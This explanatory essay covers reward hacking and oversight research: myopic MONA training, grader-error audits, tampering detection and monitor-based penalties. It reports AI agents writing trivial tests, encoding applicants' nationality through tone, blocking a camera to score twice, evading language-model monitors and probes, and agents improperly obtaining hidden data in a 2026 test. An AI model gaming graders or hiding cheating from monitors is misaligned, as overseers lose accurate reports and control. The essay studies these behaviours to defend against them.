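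Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary planning agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is protected, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. In that calculation pushing no longer helps, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point.

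If the person goes into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It still responds to the protected variable but doesn't plan to use it. The agent can also still push the person. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident, then deliberately took the path it had cleared. This partly random agent averaged 0.9 points, including a penalty of 11 points for each push, compared with −1 for the ordinary planner.

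Protecting an assessor in this way needs care, because honest feedback also depends on changes in the assessor's mind. A user should be more satisfied when the assistant has answered his email. If the designers removed all incentive to influence his satisfaction, the assistant would have no reason to answer it. They would have to remove only the incentive to influence how easily he is satisfied, while still letting his satisfaction depend on what he knows about the finished work. The two are hard to separate in a real person.

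### When influence happens without an incentive

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used simulated readers to see what happens when an agent has no incentive to change people but changes them anyway. Neural networks recommended articles to ten types of reader and earned a point for each click. Readers who clicked came back more often, and all readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. At intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. These replacements favoured networks that had made their readers' tastes more predictable.

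The researchers then protected the readers' tastes when scoring the networks. Tastes still drifted, but more slowly. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because an accurate network shows readers more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes. Even random recommendations moved tastes a little.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable makes the agent safe only if its side effects on that variable are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable stable, and they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable. Raters might not be stable in this sense. Someone who reads one agent's reports every day for a year may come to find its style convincing, even if the agent never gained from the change.

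The method also depends on a correct causal model. If the designers protect readers' tastes but forget that moods also affect clicks, the agent can still gain by changing readers' moods. When effects extend over several steps, real-world experiments generally cannot separate the part that passes through the protected variable from the rest, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Decoupled approval is a special case of the same idea, but its random draw removes much of the need for a causal model.

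### Crediting each action with its own rating

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". As in decoupled approval, training is short-sighted, giving an action no credit for later rewards, while the overseer's ratings look ahead:

ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + approval now

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but it learns from the overseer's forecasts rather than from the plans' eventual results.

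Suppose that an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks whether each test is correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the share of tests that it passes:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 |

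Under ordinary training, trivial tests get a reward of 2 and the alternative gets 1.6, so the agent's habit of writing trivial tests grows stronger. Under MONA, both get 1, so training doesn't push the agent either way, even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are trivial. But if trivial tests were also slightly more likely to be correct, MONA would favour them too, because the advantage would then be in the first step's own reward.

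*MONA* calls the scheme in the table multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. In the causal influence diagram for one MONA action, no arrows lead from the action through later situations to the score used to train that action. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up an easy assessment for later.

An action still affects its own approval, which leaves a large gap: the agent gains by making the action look better than it is. Training chatbots on ratings of single answers is already short-sighted in this sense. MONA would not have protected Wen and colleagues' evaluators, because the persuasion took place within a single answer.

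The researchers reply that single steps are easier to check and can do less harm. Designers can also make the steps smaller, until no single step could have an unacceptable effect. This is reasonable for an agent that clicks buttons or runs commands, but it helps less with persuasion, because one paragraph can mislead a reader.

### MONA against ordinary training

The Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In each main comparison, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This design isolates the effect of short-sighted training, much as judging the same patients once with blinding and once without isolates the effect of blinding.

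For the first task, which involved writing tests and programs, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on 649 short programming problems. Ordinary training produced higher recorded reward than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on separate tests that the agent had not written. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinarily trained agent was writing trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every time, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

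All ten training runs for each method fit this pattern, but the setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the right decision was always to grant Welsh applicants a loan and refuse English ones, while income and expenses indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

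The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor hardly ever found a mention of nationality. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both applicants earned $355 a year more than they spent. The agent mentioned the Welsh woman's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned of the English woman's "extremely low margin". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

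The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The lack of objections from the monitor was therefore poor evidence that the decisions were fair, whether or not the penalty had any effect.

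The third task, Camera Dropbox, took place on a grid of four squares by four. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original researchers' data:

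| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

An agent might avoid cheating only because it never discovers how. To rule this out, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent learned to stop doing this in about as many rounds as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

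The MONA experiments also tested training that looks several steps ahead, which falls between MONA and ordinary training. The further ahead training looked, the more often the agent cheated. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, training could look further ahead before cheating appeared. Developers rarely know how many steps the shortest cheat requires, so they would have to make a cautious guess about how far ahead training can safely look.

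The results are clear, but the researchers designed these tasks to make cheating easy to produce and observe. They also built a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected the agents to collude under ordinary training and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the task could not show any benefit from MONA. It is still unknown whether MONA would help with large groups of agents, like those that shared a message board during OpenAI's test in July 2026.

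### Why the overseer must not use the results

An obvious way to improve the approval, seeing how each action turns out, can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the rating of the summary with the score a separate, fixed model got when it used that summary to make a decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, since it could influence the other model's decisions even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later ones.

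*MONA* arranges the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent misses plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
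| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a successful cheat and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task and uses the resulting score | This is ordinary training |

In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without revealing that it would come from cheating. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating.

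Just as an outcome assessor in a trial has to see the result without learning the treatment, an overseer in MONA has to see the action without learning how it eventually turned out. However, in the discussion of the blog post that accompanied *MONA*, one of the researchers suggested that an overseer of a computer-using agent should see the immediate effect of each action, to avoid silly mistakes.

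### What the agent loses

MONA agents cannot easily learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts at first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rated the move low, and an agent trained on that rating would have learned to avoid it.

The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose approval measures how well an expert would do if they took over after the agent's action. In some position, the expert would normally choose a move worth 5 points, but another move would lead to 7 if the expert played on from there. The MONA agent learns to choose the second move. *MONA* proves that with this kind of approval and perfect training, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent cannot learn from this approval that a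 third move is worth 9 points if those points depend on later moves the expert would never make.

Whether the loss matters depends on how good the recorded reward is. The rules of Go determine who has won, so an agent trained to be short-sighted would miss strong moves and be no safer. In the programming task, the recorded reward was faulty, and the MONA agent scored lower on it but did better at the real task.

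Poor forecasts make the loss worse. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The fully short-sighted agent still did the task when the errors were small, but often failed when they were larger. Training the agent to optimize over a few steps restored performance, but optimizing over too many brought back the cheating.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour, which no developer would have for a real task. Heath instead trained two simple statistical models on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

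That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath's best run also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back. The study also doesn't independently replicate the main result, because the 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the original data rather than new training.

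A reader of the blog post proposed comparing MONA with a simpler method, in which the overseer chooses the actions itself. If a trusted AI overseer can recognise good actions, it may be able to do the task safely without a second agent. One of the researchers replied that agents improved on their starting performance under MONA, which suggests they were learning more than an equally capable overseer already knew. The improvement only partly supports this, because in the programming task the agent had instructions to perform badly and the model that rated its tests did not. A direct comparison would show whether MONA performs well enough to justify its extra complexity.

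In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, except where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable. They thought developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. The OpenAI incident a year later, in which staff were slow to understand the alerts, casts some doubt on that assumption. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

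### Incentives in training and behaviour afterwards

Even with perfect short-sighted training, an agent might still take steps that set up a favourable assessment later. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. The agent could also, by chance, reach a situation where it can complete a cheat in one step. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for cheats, which seems right as long as successful cheats are rare and hard to find.

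A more serious objection is that an agent's goals may differ from the reward that trained it. The researchers credit this objection partly to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*. A capable language model can reason about the future even if no update ever gave it credit for later rewards. If it has picked up a long-term goal from its other training, it might choose a step now that commits its later selves to that goal. MONA doesn't reward such a step, but it may not remove the goal.

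An incentive can also return after training through an ordinary instruction. Someone might ask a MONA-trained agent to get the highest total on a series of tests, and the agent might work out that making the early tests easy would raise its total. Researchers could check for this by training one model with MONA and an otherwise identical one with ordinary methods, giving both that instruction on unfamiliar tasks, and comparing how often each rigs the early steps.

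## Auditing an assessor that the agent can learn to exploit

An agent that gains nothing by rigging later assessments can still gain by making its current work look better than it is. Even if a grader wrongly passes only 3% of bad work, training can lead the agent to produce only that kind of bad work. Developers therefore need to keep measuring the grader's errors as the agent changes, and clinical trials that used two assessors for the same patients suggest how to do it.

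### How a 3% error can take over

Suppose that an agent does good work 10% of the time, and that its grader passes all of the good work and 3% of the bad:

share of all work that passes = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.03) = 12.7%

share of passed work that is bad = 0.027 ÷ 0.127 = 21%

The same error would do little harm in a trial. If one dressing heals 10% of wounds and another heals 20%, and the assessor records 3% of the unhealed wounds in each group as healed, the recorded healing rates are 12.7% and 22.4%. The difference shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 9.7, and the error rate stays at 3% because wounds don't adapt to the assessor.

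Training gives good work and wrongly passed work the same reward, so it favours whichever the agent can produce more reliably. Suppose that practice could raise the agent's honest success rate to 50%, but some trick gets bad work past the grader every time. The trick then earns about twice as much, and the agent may end up using nothing else:

| | Before training | After the agent learns the trick |
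|---|---|---|
| Work that is good | 10% | 0% |
| Work that passes | 12.7% | 100% |
| Passed work that is bad | 21% | 100% |
| Bad work that passes | 3% | 100% |

The grader hasn't changed, but the kind of work it misgrades has gone from 2.7% of the agent's output to all of it.

A reward can even rank most of an agent's work correctly and still lead training astray. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers to a question:

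| Answer | How often the agent gives it at first | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who checked the reward on A and B, which make up 98% of the answers, would find that it is higher for the better one. But an agent that maximises this reward will always answer C, and the average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

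### What training does to a grader's errors

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in reward models. As training went on, the reward model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the "true" scores in that study came from another reward model used in place of people, so the result applies to human judgement only by inference. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the decline mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers, because training makes those answers more common. Performance can look acceptable after light training and collapse with more.

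Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the 3% example in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a grader that had the right answers, and introduced one fault into the grader at a time. The table shows how many new problems one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, solved after training.

| Fault in the grader | Problems solved |
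|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Passes anything containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes anything containing the word "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors hardly mattered, even at a rate of 50%, because the model couldn't cause them. When the grader accepted near misses, its error rate on wrong answers rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but when it used "python" it wrote some code and made up the output.

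The grader's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, limiting it to those on one side of the right answer. The grader then made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models ended up worse. A different version of Qwen never wrote "python", so the grader's fault involving that word did not harm it.

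Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the agent can learn to trigger can stall or destroy it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

Some errors that an agent could exploit stay small. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models on 250 short programming problems and fixed the main analysis in advance. Some runs used the problems' original tests, about three for each, and others used about a hundred extra tests. In the main model, the original tests inflated the recorded reward by 8.37 percentage points. After 400 steps, though, the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75. The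 share of wrongly passed programs did not grow. Each weak set of tests passed particular wrong programs that the untrained model already wrote, so there was probably no general trick to learn.

Zhang's result is a good reason not to assume that every leak ends in collapse. But the models were small and the training was short, and an agent can gain much more from a fault that works on every problem, like the trigger words.

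### Regrading a random sample

Borrowing from the trials with two assessors, a developer can compare the grader used in training with an auditor, a second assessor that plays no part in training:

1. Save all the work that each version of the agent produces, with its logs, where the agent cannot alter them.
2. Draw a random sample after the agent has finished.
3. Mix the samples from different versions, and remove the version names, the grader's verdicts and the agent's comments on its own work.
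4. Have the auditor grade each piece.
5. Investigate the disagreements to find out which assessor was right.
6. For each version, calculate how much of the passed work was bad.

The agent must not choose or summarise the cases, or the audit will have the same weakness as an adjudication committee that sees only the heart attacks that staff report. Mixing the versions keeps an auditor that expects progress from favouring the newest one.

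Investigating disagreements matters because auditors make mistakes too. When Zhang examined the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, only about 48% were verifiably wrong. Treating the extra tests as the truth could have doubled the count of the grader's errors.

Suppose that the grader passes 12.7% of an old version's work and 60% of a new version's, while the auditor passes 10% and 12%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls the difference between average reward and average correctness the reward-correctness gap. Here it has grown from 2.7 to 48 points. The ratio of odds ratios from trials works as well, with the new version as the treatment and failure as the bad outcome:

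grader's odds ratio = (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (87.3 ÷ 12.7) = 0.097

auditor's odds ratio = (88 ÷ 12) ÷ (90 ÷ 10) = 0.81

ROR = 0.097 ÷ 0.81 = 0.12

This grader exaggerates the new version's progress far more than non-blinded assessors in trials exaggerated the benefit of treatments, where the average ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 0.71.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this audit. The researchers trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a checklist. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different companies graded the model's answers to 300 test questions against the same checklists. The researchers examined the checklist items that GPT-4o-mini had begun to credit since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only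 if all three stronger models rejected it.

The share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop. But the agent's performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

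### How much work to regrade

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether the grader has started to pass 6% of bad work instead of 3%. If the agent still does good work 10% of the time, the bad share of passed work rises from 21.3% to 35.1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of passed pieces to regrade from each version is:

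*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1676 + 0.2278) ÷ 0.0190 = 163

A random sample of all work, passed and failed, would need about 830 pieces from each version to detect the same change, because most would be bad work that the grader had rightly failed. Regrading only passed work therefore takes much less effort, but it can't reveal good work that the grader wrongly failed. Regrading a smaller sample of failed work would check for those errors.

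Catching a trick while it is still rare takes many more regrades. If one passed piece in 1,000 uses the trick, the auditor has to regrade about 3,000 passed pieces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An exploit that spreads within 50 steps could also become dominant between two widely spaced audits.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this kind of subsample check in trials. At the 78% agreement and 3% net error in their review, an 80% chance of detecting the error requires about 1,900 double assessments. The median trial in their review had 172 patients, so even assessing every patient twice would give only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

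An agent can produce thousands of pieces of work, and a program can regrade them. At 10 cents each, 1,900 regrades would cost $190. When regrading is this cheap, the objection is much weaker. It still applies if each regrade takes an hour of a specialist's time, if nobody can tell for months whether the work was good, or if the agent completes only a few long projects. In any case, a small audit that finds no errors is only weak reassurance. If 50 regrades turn up none, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

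### Detecting tampered measurements

Regrading doesn't help if the agent has altered the evidence so well that the auditor can't tell good work from bad. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) looks for a way to use the model's own knowledge instead, on the idea that a model able to predict the measurements may also represent internally whether a good result is real.

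They built four sets of examples in which several measurements can all look good even though the outcome is bad:

| Examples | Desired outcome | How the measurements can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Code swaps in an equally hard rock and fakes the readings for shine and description |
| Stories | An AI in the story meets a profit target | The AI forges a bank website and transaction records |
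| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Edits made for other reasons leave the same traces |
| Programs | A program is correct | A wrong program passes every test |

Each set had an easy part, where the measurements always matched the truth, and a harder part, where they sometimes did not. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Then, without using the true outcomes from the harder part, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

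The most successful method on most of the sets trained a probe to distinguish failed tampering from easy, untampered cases. When tampering fails, the measurements disagree. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond and the shine reading doesn't, something has probably interfered with the vault. The researchers then tested whether the probe also recognised cases where the tampering had falsified every measurement.

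Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond examples. On the stories and text properties, the best method helped but did much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes, and on the programs no method made much difference. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an agent to do it. An agent that learned to keep all its measurements consistent would leave none of the clues that the best method relied on.

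Later results are similarly mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They then tested whether detectors given only easy, correct cases could flag the faulty rule in harder ones. The detectors worked well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked for both models on every task.

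Other researchers have looked for signs of cheating during training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the changes that a piece of work would make to the model's parameters. In one experiment, this method detected cheating from the earliest checkpoints, well before it became common, but it grew less accurate once more than 90% of the work was cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on only two models, an honest one and one trained entirely on examples of cheating. The monitor was then tested on models trained on a mix of honest and cheating data, which is closer to the gradual change that a developer would need to notice.

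### Why the auditor should stay out of training

Penalising the agent whenever the auditor flags cheating makes the auditor part of the grader. The agent can then learn to exploit the auditor too, as happened with the tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiments. Developers will be tempted to add such a penalty when an audit finds cheating.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this with a small language model that wrote programs and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. They subtracted points whenever a monitor, either a probe or a larger language model, detected cheating. Most training runs still ended in cheating.

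The models had learned to get past the monitors. They made cheating look innocent to the language-model monitor, for example by adding an explanation after the code. Such explanations appeared in 5% of cheating programs without a monitor and in 29% with one. The models got past the probe at first by using cheats that it had missed from the start, and later their internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more.

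A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and wrong at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the model could not learn to exploit random mistakes.

Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but also made evasion more likely. Discarding flagged programs instead of penalising them stopped the shift in internal activity, though models could still use cheats that the probe had always missed. Discarding brought no benefit with the language-model monitor.

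Training against a monitor can still be worthwhile. Harder problems had made cheating more common, so in two other tasks Wong and colleagues used easier problems, more sensitive monitors and a stronger language-model judge. In one task, a medical chatbot could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and the changes reduced this to the level of a model trained without that loophole. But after an agent has been trained against a monitor, passing that monitor's checks is no longer independent evidence of how the agent behaves.

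A developer could use an accurate auditor to improve training instead of holding it back. Egashira and colleagues tested a mixture of their faulty grader and the perfect one. Using the perfect grader once every ten steps repaired most of the damage from near misses and "Certainly", but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. If an auditor can't be fooled, it is better used for training. But developers rarely know that an auditor can't be fooled, and if they train with one, they need another for the audit.

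A safer response to an audit that finds cheating is to repair the grader and retrain from a version of the agent saved before the cheating spread. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a grader to reject the meaningless answers it had been passing. The average number of wrongly passed answers during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search found other meaningless answers that the repaired graders passed 9% to 31% of the time, so a repaired grader also needs an audit.

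Audit results can also influence the agent through the developer's choices. Suppose an audit wrongly clears 10% of bad versions. A developer who audits up to ten bad versions, stopping when one passes, has a 65% chance of getting one cleared. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving one auditor for the final release decision.

### Errors that both assessors share

Comparing the grader's verdicts with an auditor's reveals only the grader's mistakes that the auditor doesn't share. Suppose 60% of passed work is bad, but the auditor accepts 70% of that bad work for the same reasons as the grader. The auditor will then find that only 18% of passed work is bad. A larger sample will make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

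Keeping the auditor out of training does not guarantee that the agent can't fool it. For three of the training runs with a language-model monitor, Wong and colleagues tested three other language models that had not been used in training. The training monitor's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of the other three fell by 30% to 34%, so the explanations that fooled one monitor evidently fooled the others too.

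Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong graders made very different numbers of mistakes but almost the same kinds, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement. They acknowledge that their three auditors may share some of these weaknesses. An auditor that works differently is therefore more useful than another language model. It might run the program on new inputs or wait to see whether a prediction comes true.

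Even two perfect assessors will miss a harm that neither is told to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after training with the stronger medical grader. When the three auditors used the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or things to avoid.

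Developers can have some auditors judge the work without a checklist, or search it for anything unusual. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which an auditing agent given no information about the grader's planted biases identified all six training runs in which a model had exploited them. But an auditor can notice only what the saved work shows. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, regrading the agents' answers might have revealed that some agents had obtained the hidden data improperly, but finding the break-in at Hugging Face would also have required examining what the agents did outside the test.
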